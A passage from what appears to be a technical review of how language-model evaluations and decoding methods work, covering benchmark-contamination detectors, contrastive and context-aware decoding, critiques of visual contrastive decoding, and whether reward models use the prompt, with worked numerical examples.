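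The gap was widest on WikiMIA, where the seen texts are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the unseen ones cover events after the start of 2023. With 5% of unseen pages wrongly flagged, the best published detector identified 43.2% of the seen ones. Checking whether a page mentions any date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%, and a classifier that looks only at which words appear identified 94.7%. Using seen and unseen texts closer in date didn't entirely remove these differences. Research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to one conference.

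Some of the other margins were tiny (79.9% against 79.6% on another Wikipedia collection), and the result means only that these collections can't show whether the detectors find memorised material. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a remedy for models that make predictions from tables. The whole detection procedure is repeated on a second model with entirely different training data, keeping the same "seen" and "unseen" labels. Any success on the second model must come from differences between the datasets, so only the extra accuracy on the target model counts as a sign of exposure.

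### Naming the faulty file

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. Normally a model gets the issue and the project's code and has to fix the bug. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the project's name and the issue, and asked for the path of the file that needed changing. The models were right 60 to 76% of the time.

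There are innocent ways to do this. About a quarter of the issues mention a file path or an import statement, and an error message may name the faulty component. Popular projects also have well-known layouts. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same test on other issues and on other projects. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored as follows:

| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues without a path or import |
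|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

The last row is the closest to a clean baseline. It shows that o3 named the right file more than half the time in projects such as PyTorch and pandas, which supply no SWE-bench tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified is 21 points higher. Liang and colleagues attribute much of this gap to familiarity with the 12 projects in the benchmark, but 17 of the 21 points disappear on newer issues from the same projects, which suggests that memory of particular issues explains more of it. Some of those 17 points may not come from memory, because people screened the Verified issues for clarity, and a clear issue makes the file easier to infer.

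In the full task, a model can also copy the fix from the issue description, without remembering it or working it out. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) shows an issue whose text contains the exact code needed, and *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches in which 32.67% of the issue descriptions included the complete solution.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much familiarity adds to scores on the full task by disguising the projects. The researchers reworded the issues, renamed files and functions (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing its behaviour. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, and GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issues had little or no effect.

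Strange names could make code harder whether or not a model had memorised it, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, though it took about 8% more steps with it. This is the right kind of control, but the sample is small. GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss on the new tasks would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could have hidden.

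Even when a model has seen a fix, it may not be able to use it. *BenchChecker* (2026) examines 30 bugs that the top ten entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard consistently failed to fix, even though it classes the fixes as seen. In 16 of them, the entries had trouble finding the faulty code. One leading entry solved 394 of the 500 tasks (79%) and 130 of the 174 left after BenchChecker's filter (75%). Evidently, exposure can be widespread and still have a fairly small effect on the total score.

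### Filling the wrong options with right answers

Yao and colleagues wanted to detect models that had learned a test without learning its wording. They trained models on translated test questions and then tested them in English. Training LLaMA3-8B on a French version of MMLU raised its score on the English original from 64% to 79%. A completion test, in which the model had to produce the answer options, failed to detect the French training. The model trained on French got 2% of the text right, compared with 10% for the original model and 73% for a model trained on the English questions.

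The choice-confusion test replaces every wrong option with the correct answer to some other question in the benchmark. This makes the question much easier for someone who understands it, because the new options are usually unrelated to it. A model that has only memorised which answers are correct can't use that to choose, because every option is now a correct answer to some question in the benchmark.

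| LLaMA3-8B | Original options | Replaced options | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no added training | 63.8% | 90.1% | +26.3 |
| MMLU, trained on the test | 98.0% | 81.0% | −17.0 |
| MMLU, trained on a French translation | 79.2% | 36.5% | −42.7 |
| MathQA, no added training | 42.0% | 55.6% | +13.6 |
| MathQA, trained on the test | 97.8% | 98.1% | +0.3 |

On MathQA, a set of mathematical problems, the contaminated model didn't get worse. Yao and colleagues suggest that the answers, mostly numbers, are hard to remember separately from their questions. The smaller gain on MathQA is also weak evidence, since a model that already scores 97.8% can't gain more than 2.2 points.

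The same arithmetic is also a problem for models whose history is unknown. Yao and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi-2 as possibly contaminated on MMLU because it gained only 1.2 points when the options were made easier. But Phi-2 started at 23.8%, about chance, so contamination had certainly not inflated its score, and a model that guesses at random gains nothing from easier options.

### Do the detectors agree?

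Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, ran five detectors, including Golchin and Surdeanu's completion test, on eight benchmarks. The detectors ranked the cases differently, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. Of the ten correlations between pairs of detectors, the strongest was 0.32 and the other nine lay between −0.20 and 0.10.

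Disagreement between detectors doesn't show which one to distrust, so Samuel and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-70B on known portions of six benchmarks, with worked solutions in place of the original answers. None of the detectors' results tracked how much of each benchmark the model had trained on. On HumanEval, a coding test, the completion test found four near matches before training and none after the model had trained on a quarter of the items.

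One of the five, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of the least likely words in a text. Samuel and colleagues were surprised that its values fell after training. Log probabilities can't be positive, but the printed values are, so the sign is presumably reversed and the fall means that the texts became more probable, as one would expect. However, unseen texts became more probable too. On ARC, a set of science questions, the value fell by 1.78 for the part that had half its items used in training and by 1.73 for the part left out entirely. The model before training is a nearly ideal reference model, but subtracting its score still hardly separates the two parts.

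Wang and colleagues found the same problem in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They deliberately contaminated such models and tried ten detectors on them. Some of the models had heavily inflated scores, yet nearly all the detectors did little better than chance. The detectors look for a gap in confidence between seen and unseen questions, and this gap had mostly closed because the models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind. A clean result from these detectors is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model's developer kept the test out of training.

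## How does contrastive decoding subtract the prior as a model writes?

The tests described so far change how much credit a model's answers get, but not the answers themselves. The same subtraction can also be used to choose the answer, most simply when a question has a fixed list of options.

One such question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and offers a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a language model spreads its probability over every string that could come next, so most of the probability for this idea goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and the rarer "whirlpool bath" gets very little. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe this as different wordings of one idea competing for a fixed total of probability. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly ranks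 "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

They divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt:

score = P(option | question) / P(option | neutral prompt)

For the bath question, the neutral prompt is "? the answer is:". For a sentence that begins "The bar closed because", it is "because". The prompt includes these words because the options' probabilities are erratic when nothing comes before them. The score is the ratio from the three-answer example, with the question as the evidence, so it removes the prior entirely.

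With the largest GPT-3 model, dividing raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on the set that contains the bath question. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another set of school science questions. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock answers in ARC Easy, such as one about ocean water evaporating and condensing to form clouds. The familiar phrase was often correct there, so the prior helped the model choose the right answer.

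If Bayes' rule holds, the division should rank the options by how well each one predicts the question. COPA, a set of causes and effects, allows a direct check because each pair can be reversed, for example by measuring the probability of "the bar closed" after "it was 3 AM so". The largest GPT-3 scored 89.2% by division and 83.6% in the reversed form. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gap to the less natural wording of the reversed sentences. They also argue that reversal removes the competition between wordings, and that this explains why division helps. The evidence for that is mixed, since the same model scored 85.2% with plain probabilities in the original direction, which is higher than its reversed score.

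### Calibrating with an empty question

Some of a model's leanings come from the prompt. GPT-3 users often put a few worked examples before the real item, and *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that the order of these examples could greatly change accuracy. With one positive and one negative film review as examples, a small GPT-3 model classified 88.5% of new reviews correctly. Swapping the two examples cut this to 51.3%, about chance. The model tended to repeat whichever label came last.

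Replacing the review with a "content-free" input such as "N/A" measures the model's leaning toward one label. An unbiased model should rate this input 50% positive, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability for the review by that label's probability for "N/A" and picks the label with the larger result. A review that GPT-3 rates 60% positive and 40% negative gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. With two labels, this raises the cut-off for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%.

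The gains were large where GPT-3 had been doing badly. When the largest model sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 topics with no examples, its accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. With eight examples, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 86.9% on the same task but fell from 95.6% to 95.3% on film reviews. The case for subtraction is strong here because a preference for the last label in the prompt is clearly not knowledge. But the method assumes that every label is equally common, so it would also discard a correct prior that most reviews are positive.

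Calibration also depends on which input is treated as content-free. In one of the film-review tests, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the dummy input was "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man". *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a worse failure in tasks that compare two texts. If "N/A" fills both slots, the model leans towards "entailment", which is reasonable because "N/A" follows from "N/A". The dummy input then creates the bias it was supposed to measure. Strings of random words also failed on this task.

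### Context-aware decoding

When a model writes freely, there is no list of options to rescore, so contrastive decoding must subtract the prior at every token. The aim is usually to keep the text close to a document. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of facts and asked for a text containing all of them and no others. No model got this exactly right in more than 30% of its texts.

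Context-aware decoding, from Shi and colleagues, starts with the ordinary probability of the next token given the document, and multiplies it by a power of the ratio:

p_new ∝ p_with × (p_with / p_without)^α

Here p_with is the token's probability with the document, p_without is its probability without the document, and ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. Both runs see the question and everything the model has written so far. Collecting the powers gives

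p_new ∝ p_with^(1+α) × p_without^(−α)

The number α sets how strongly the prior is subtracted. At α = 0 the run without the document has no effect. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the document contradicts what the model has learned. Programs usually apply the subtraction to logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. They take (1 + α) times the score with the document and subtract α times the score without it. This requires access to the scores, so the method doesn't work with a model whose owner releases only the text.

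The formula looks as if it removes the prior, but it doesn't. Let L be the ratio p_with / p_without. Then p_with is p_without × L, and substituting this into the formula gives

p_new ∝ p_without × L^(1+α)

The prior is still there, at full strength. What has changed is the power of L. Ordinary Bayesian updating is prior × L, which counts the evidence once. With α = 1 the rule counts it twice, as if a second, independent document had turned up with the same contents. The earlier example, with its three answers, shows how this differs from ranking by the ratio alone:

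| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | p_without | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary decoding | p_without × L | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Context-aware, α = 0.5 | p_without × L^1.5 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | p_without × L² | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Ratio alone | L | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

B overtakes A once α passes about 0.22. The evidence neither helps nor hurts C, whose prior was low, so context-aware decoding keeps it last unless α is very high (above about 4.8 in this example). Ranking by the ratio alone puts C ahead of A.

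The best reason to count the same document twice is that models seem to underreact to evidence. The models that Imran and colleagues tested moved only about a third to a half as far as they should have. If a model's L is too weak by that much, raising it to a power between about 2 and 3 would correct it, which corresponds to an α between roughly 1 and 2. This calculation is only suggestive, and a higher power increases the error whenever the evidence moves a model the wrong way.

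### What happened on text

Shi and colleagues tested open models that are now several generations old. One of their tests, NQ-Swap, takes a question with a document that answers it and replaces the answer in the document with another name. A model that follows the document should give the new name. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with α = 1. Another test asks the model to give a proverb an altered ending, such as completing "Better late than" with "early". Ordinary decoding produced "never", and context-aware decoding produced "early". LLaMA's score on that test rose from 25.8% to 50.6%.

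Context-aware decoding also improved summaries. When summarizing an article about the death of the Irish actor Lally, a model using ordinary decoding added that he was 82, which was not in the part of the article shown. With context-aware decoding, the summary left out his age. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the method raised LLaMA's score on FactKB, which automatically checks whether a summary agrees with its source, from 76.8 to 87.8.

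Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, repeated the summary tests with eight models and a lower α of 0.3. FactKB scores rose for six of the eight on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and for all eight on a set of BBC articles. On a set of debates, where the summaries were written to answer a question, raising α from 0 to 0.5 increased the average FactKB score from 32.7 to 38.7 but reduced word overlap with a human-written summary from 15.5 to 14.5. Xu suspects that the human summaries used words that weren't in the source, so a model that stuck closely to the source would match them less well.

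The second run also slows decoding. On one graphics card, Xu measured 0.042 seconds per token with ordinary decoding and 0.077 with both runs. Running both in parallel takes more memory instead of more time.

### Letting the strength vary

A fixed α treats every token alike, although most tokens in an answer are not in dispute. Three later methods try to adjust the strength as the model writes. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, put all of them into one formula:

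p_new ∝ p_without^(1−τ) × p_with^τ

This is the same as p_without × L^τ, so τ is the number of times the evidence counts. Context-aware decoding has τ = 1 + α. When τ is between 0 and 1, the result falls between the two runs, and when τ is above 1, the result is further from the prior than the run with the document.

AdaCAD sets τ to 1 plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divergence is 0 when they are identical and can't exceed 1, so AdaCAD changes almost nothing where the runs agree. In the three-answer example, the divergence is about 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the logarithm used, and A would stay ahead with 0.49 against 0.41 for B.

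*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COIECD, which sorts the possible next tokens into two groups. It compares how surprising each token is when the model has the document with how uncertain the model was without it. Tokens for which the difference is within a normal range count as free of conflict and get τ = α, while the others get τ = 1 + α. At the usual α = 1, COIECD decodes the first group normally and counts the document's effect twice for the second.

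CoCoA combines three signals: the difference between the runs, the change in the model's uncertainty, and how far the leading token is ahead of the runner-up. According to Jiang and colleagues, CoCoA's paper gives a τ between 0 and 1, which would make the model more cautious than ordinary decoding, but its public code defaults to 1.5.

The methods adjust α because a fixed value can make answers worse when the document and the model's prior don't conflict. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with the correct document supplied and α apparently set to 1 throughout.

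| Model | Ordinary | Context-aware | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 23.8% | 34.0% | Shi and colleagues |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 85.5% | 82.5% | Shi and colleagues |
| FLAN-T5-3B | 46.0% | 38.9% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Llama2-13B | 46.5% | 46.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Llama2-13B | 46.5% | 30.4% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Llama3-8B | 31.6% | 14.8% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 21.9% | Jiang and colleagues |

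The two rows for Llama2-13B are hard to reconcile. The ordinary scores are almost equal, yet context-aware decoding does no harm in one study and lowers the score by 16 points in the other. Perhaps the studies used different prompt wording or different rules for where an answer ends. Different ending rules would matter a great deal, because in many of the failures that Jiang and colleagues describe, the model doesn't stop in the right place.

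Llama3-8B tended to keep writing after it had answered. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it correctly answered Sudan but then went on copying from the document, which an exact-match test marks as wrong. To see how this happens, suppose that with the document, the model would stop after "Sudan" with probability 0.6 and continue with probability 0.4. Without the document, those probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.1. At α = 1 the score for stopping is 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4 and the score for continuing is 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6, so the model now continues four times out of five. The document had raised the probability of continuing from 0.1 to 0.4, and the formula exaggerated that increase.

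Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite problem and cut "Greenland shark" down to "Greenland". Mistral-7B sometimes collapsed into rows of underscores or scraps of web pages. A token can get the highest score even when it is very improbable with the document. If its probability is 0.0001 with the document and one in a billion without it, its score at α = 1 is 10. A sensible token with a probability of 0.5 in both runs scores only 0.5.

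The adaptive methods did better than the fixed one, but they seldom beat ordinary decoding in this study. On the same questions, AdaCAD scored 28.3% with Llama3-8B and 57.2% with Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below ordinary decoding in both cases. COIECD scored 22.3% and 53.2%. Yuan and colleagues had reported that COIECD beat ordinary decoding on these questions with all three models in their main comparison. (Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which can also move back towards the prior when the document is wrong.)

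### Subtracting a blurred picture

Models that answer questions about images often mention objects that aren't there, perhaps because the objects are common in that kind of scene. Visual contrastive decoding tries to correct this with the same formula. The baseline run uses the picture with random noise added, on the theory that the model will rely more on its prior when the picture is unclear. Subtracting the baseline should leave the part of the answer that comes from the picture.

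Contrastive decoding also applies a plausibility constraint, which stops absurd tokens from being chosen for their ratio alone. It discards every token whose probability with the clear picture is less than β times the leading token's, where β is usually 0.1. In one example, a model asked whether a picture contains a cell phone gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. The threshold is 9.12%, so "Yes" is discarded before any subtraction.

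Two related methods change the baseline. Instruction contrastive decoding keeps the picture and adds a misleading instruction. Self-introspective decoding keeps only the parts of the picture that the model's early layers treat as least important. Much of the support for these methods comes from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" in which half the correct answers are "yes".

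In *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (April 2025), Yin, Si and Wang argued that the improvements had nothing to do with seeing better. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, said "yes" to 39.2% of one set of POPE questions with clear pictures but only 28.2% with noisy ones. The noise had made the model say "no" more often, which is sensible when little is visible, rather than imagine objects. Subtracting a run that leans towards "no" pushes every answer towards "yes".

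LLaVA had been saying "yes" too rarely, so accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% when visual contrastive decoding raised the share of "yes" answers to 46.4%. On a harder set built from a different image collection, the model already said "yes" 54.0% of the time. Visual contrastive decoding raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods that push the model towards "yes" without using a second picture. One adds a line to the prompt telling the model to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. The table gives accuracy, with the share of "yes" answers in brackets. Every run used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

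| Model and question set | Greedy | Visual contrastive | Sham prompt | Sham rule for close calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | 87.1 (39) | 88.6 (46) | 87.6 (40) | 89.6 (44) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, random | 86.7 (39) | 89.2 (44) | 90.2 (46) | 90.0 (49) |
| Qwen-VL-7B, random | 85.9 (38) | 87.7 (41) | 87.3 (42) | 88.2 (44) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | 83.6 (43) | 81.9 (53) | 83.7 (44) | 83.6 (50) |
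| LLaVA-1.5-13B, adversarial | 84.3 (41) | 83.8 (50) | 84.5 (51) | 83.9 (55) |
| Qwen-VL-7B, adversarial | 84.0 (40) | 84.5 (44) | 84.1 (45) | 84.8 (48) |

The rule for close calls beat visual contrastive decoding in all six rows and in three more rows on a set of intermediate difficulty. The sham prompt did about as well as the real method.

Calibration is a weak defence of the real method, because a cut-off that moves the same way for every picture doesn't help a model tell a chair from an empty corner. Zhao and colleagues did improve accuracy by moving a cut-off, which they did by subtracting the model's answer to an input with no content, such as "N/A". But a noisy picture is a poor stand-in for "N/A", since "no" is the right answer to most questions about noise.

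### Sampling and the plausibility constraint

The other half of the April 2025 critique is about studies that used sampling, where the model draws its next token at random according to the probabilities. In the cell phone example, plain sampling would give the wrong answer, "Yes", 8.8% of the time. The plausibility constraint prevents this by deleting "Yes", and the subtraction contributes nothing.

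Yin and colleagues therefore tried sampling with the constraint but without the subtraction. This raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points across nine combinations of model and question set. Visual contrastive decoding beat the constraint alone in all nine, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. On average, the constraint supplied about 70% of the gain, not nearly all of it, as they conclude. Some of the rest may come from the push towards "yes", but these figures don't show whether it does.

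Visual contrastive decoding showed less benefit outside yes/no questions. With greedy decoding, it made LLaVA's captions slightly worse, raising the share that mentioned an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

### Does the correction know which answers are wrong?

In a second critique, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and recorded how far visual contrastive decoding moved the log odds of "yes" on each one. If subtraction works as intended, it should lower the odds of a mistaken "yes" and leave those of a correct "yes" unchanged.

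The subtraction shifted the 257 mistaken answers towards "yes" by 3.32 on average, and the 3,453 correct ones by 3.60. Individually, 96.5% of the mistaken answers moved in that direction. Ranking the answers by the size of the shift separated mistaken from correct ones 52.3% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. The test was sensitive enough that when the researchers mixed in an artificial correction that did target mistakes, they could detect it at about a twenty-fourth of the size of the real shift. The model also had the information it needed, since a simple classifier reading its internal activations could tell quite early in the network whether the object was present. But the run with the noisy picture retained much of that information too, so the subtraction largely cancelled it.

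They also replaced the subtraction with a single number, added to the log odds of "yes" on all 9,000 questions. The best number, 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.04% for visual contrastive decoding. That number had a slight advantage because it was chosen on the same questions. In a fairer test, they took the average shift that visual contrastive decoding produced and applied it to every question, which gave 86.48%. This was still higher than visual contrastive decoding itself, so the variation in its shift from picture to picture was making the answers less accurate.

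In their caption tests, Bendre and colleagues included two newer models and separated the effect of the constraint from that of the subtraction. The table gives the percentage of captions, over 500 images, that mention at least one object not in the image.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling, constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
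| Constraint and visual contrastive | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Constraint and self-introspective | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for all three models. Adding visual contrastive decoding to the constraint undid about two thirds of the constraint's benefit on Qwen and most or all of it on the other models.

The last sham method replaced the subtraction with random numbers that had the same average and spread. On LLaVA, 51.4% of the captions then mentioned an absent object, compared with 57.2% for visual contrastive decoding. Random numbers can't improve a caption, so the gap between 51.4% and the 53.4% for the constraint alone is probably chance. But it is hard to see how a useful signal could do almost six points worse than random numbers.

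Self-introspective decoding did somewhat better. It beat greedy decoding by 0.4 points on the POPE questions. On LLaVA, it tended to raise the scores of objects that were present and lower those of absent ones, as intended, but with the other two models it raised both. The models in the two critiques are all small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the question-by-question analysis covers only one of them.

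### Does the critique apply to text?

Most of this doesn't apply to questions where a document contradicts the model's memory. Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding on both sides of the comparison, and their method has no plausibility constraint. A general push towards one answer couldn't help either, because the correct answer on NQ-Swap is a different name each time and the model can only get it from the document. So the rise from 9.6% to 37.7% must come from the model using the document more.

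Both Shi and colleagues and Xu, however, generated their summaries by sampling, and context-aware decoding can make sampling less random even without a plausibility constraint. Without the article, a model can't predict the next word of a summary well, so it gives many tokens similar probabilities. If they were all equal, p_without would drop out of the formula and leave p_with^(1+α). At α = 0.5, that turns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 into about 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, has the same effect and needs only a single run. The real probabilities are never quite equal, so this can't explain all of the improvement in FactKB scores, but some of it may come from less random writing rather than closer attention to the article.

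## Do reward models judge a response to the prompt, or the response alone?

Contrastive decoding corrects a model's default tendencies as it generates text. Developers can also try to correct them during training, where a reward model often scores the responses. The reward model's evidence is the prompt, and a reward model that ignored it would give a response the same score whatever the user had asked.

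Most reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a response that people (or another AI model) chose, and a response that they rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired comparison, turns the two scores into a probability that the chosen response wins:

P(chosen wins | prompt) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of chosen − score of rejected

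The training loss is the negative log of this probability, averaged over all pairs, so training lowers the loss by widening the gaps. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 1 gives 0.73 and 0.31, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and 0.05.

To see what this loss can't detect, it helps to write the score as a sum of three parts:

score = a(prompt) + b(response) + c(prompt, response)

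The first part is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any amount to all the scores for one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, and warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. The other two parts affect the gap, but the loss depends only on their sum. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, call b the prompt-free reward and c the prompt-related reward. They point out that examples in a preference dataset usually contain different pairs of responses. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning which responses look good, without using the prompts, and hardly any example will contradict what it has learned.

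The part that cancels can carry useful information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used reward models to pick the best 30% of responses from a pool covering 378 prompts, then checked the selections against human ratings from 0 to 4. Six open models picked responses with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from other responses to the same prompt. This can't change the ranking of two responses to one prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33. Some prompts had received better responses than others, and the subtraction removed that information. Three of the six models had been trained only on pairs, so they had learned this information even though their loss didn't require it.

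### Swapping and removing the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested this by keeping each pair of responses and changing the prompt. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, and two of the datasets used to train it, replacing each prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred near their original values. One would expect them to shrink towards zero, because two recipes are equally useless to a user who asked for a poem.

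This result is striking, but it covers only one model on data it had already seen, so the model may have partly memorised which responses people chose. The ideal gap may also not be exactly zero, because one recipe can be better written than another even when nobody asked for one.

In the Salesforce study *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the input to models that score solutions to maths problems. Removing the problem statement changed the scores least. Pairing the solution with a different problem changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones generally changed them most. The researchers also used the scores to pick the best of several solutions, and the table gives the selected solutions' average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

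| Scoring model | No selection | Correct problem | Problem removed | Wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, scores outcomes, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, scores steps, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models check whether a solution is coherent and do not really understand the problem. The removal test gives only weak support for this. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and shows what is being calculated, so a careful human marker could also grade many solutions without the question sheet. Removing the problem also reduced the benefit of selection. With the Llama models, it eliminated 3.0 of the 10.4 accuracy points gained through selection in one case and 1.9 of the 8.2 in the other.

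The other two changes suggest that the models use the problem when they have it. If the numbers in the problem change, the old solution is usually wrong, so its score should change. With the wrong problem, the Llama models selected no better than chance, which is the opposite of what Mao and colleagues found when they swapped prompts. The most likely reason is that the maths models learned from solutions marked correct or incorrect rather than from preference pairs. A solution to a different problem is incorrect, while a pleasant answer to a different question may still look like the answers people choose.

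More recent preference-trained models also react to the prompt, though not always in desirable ways. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored the same responses under two versions of a prompt that differed only in a demographic detail. Responses scored higher under the "white" version than under the "black" one, by 0.331 when they had been written for the "white" version and by 0.153 when they had been written for the "black" version.

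In the three-part sum, the midpoint of about 0.24 belongs to *a*, the preference for the prompt itself. It cancels in any comparison of responses to the same prompt, as in some reinforcement learning methods. Half the difference, about 0.09, belongs to *c*, the bonus for a response that matches its own prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models are sensitive to the prompt in a more useful way. The correlation between each prompt's average reward score and its average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, it fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Current reward models evidently use the prompt, so the important question is how much of the difference in score between two responses depends on it.

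### Splitting the score gap

Mao and colleagues estimate this from the reward model's own scores. They take a pair of responses, compute the gap under many prompts, and look for a single number, the prompt-free gap, to subtract from all of them. What remains under each prompt is the prompt-related gap. The condition is that the prompt-related part must be neutral on average:

average over prompts of 1 / (1 + e^(−(gap − prompt-free gap))) = 1/2

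Once the prompt-free gap is removed, someone who didn't know the prompt would give each response an even chance of being preferred. Mao and colleagues derive this condition by requiring zero mutual information between the prompt-related preference and the overall preference between the two responses.

Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the chosen response leads by 3 under one and by 1 under the other. The prompt-free gap is 2, and the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1. These correspond to winning probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which average 0.50.

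A computer finds the number by binary search, without needing a second reward model. The average probability always falls as the subtracted number rises, so each result shows whether the next guess should be higher or lower. If scores run from 0 to 5, the gap must lie between −5 and 5, and the first guess is the midpoint, 0. This gives an average of 0.84, which is too high, so the answer lies between 0 and 5. The next guess, 2.5, gives 0.40, which is too low. The third, 1.25, gives 0.64, and further guesses close in on 2.

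In this example the ordinary average of the two gaps is also 2. The methods give different results when a few prompts produce extreme scores. Mao and colleagues imagine a response that scores a million under one prompt in a thousand and 0 under the rest, and a rival that scores 0 under the rare prompts and 1 under the rest. The average gap is about 999 in favour of the first response, although the rival wins under 99.9% of prompts. Their condition gives a prompt-free gap of about −1, in favour of the rival, because a probability can't exceed 1 however large the score.

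The result also depends on which prompts go into the average. In principle, each prompt should count in proportion to how likely it was to produce these two responses. These weights can be calculated if a language model wrote the responses and its probabilities are available. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the true prompt a fixed share of the weight and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts.

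That share strongly affects the split. Suppose the gap of 3 is the one under the true prompt, and that prompt's weight rises from 50% to 80%. The prompt-free gap rises from 2 to about 2.7, and the prompt-related gap under the true prompt shrinks from 1 to about 0.3. At 100%, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. The split therefore depends partly on convention, so it seems safer to use it to compare pairs than to measure how much a model relies on the prompt.

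### Using the split to order the training data

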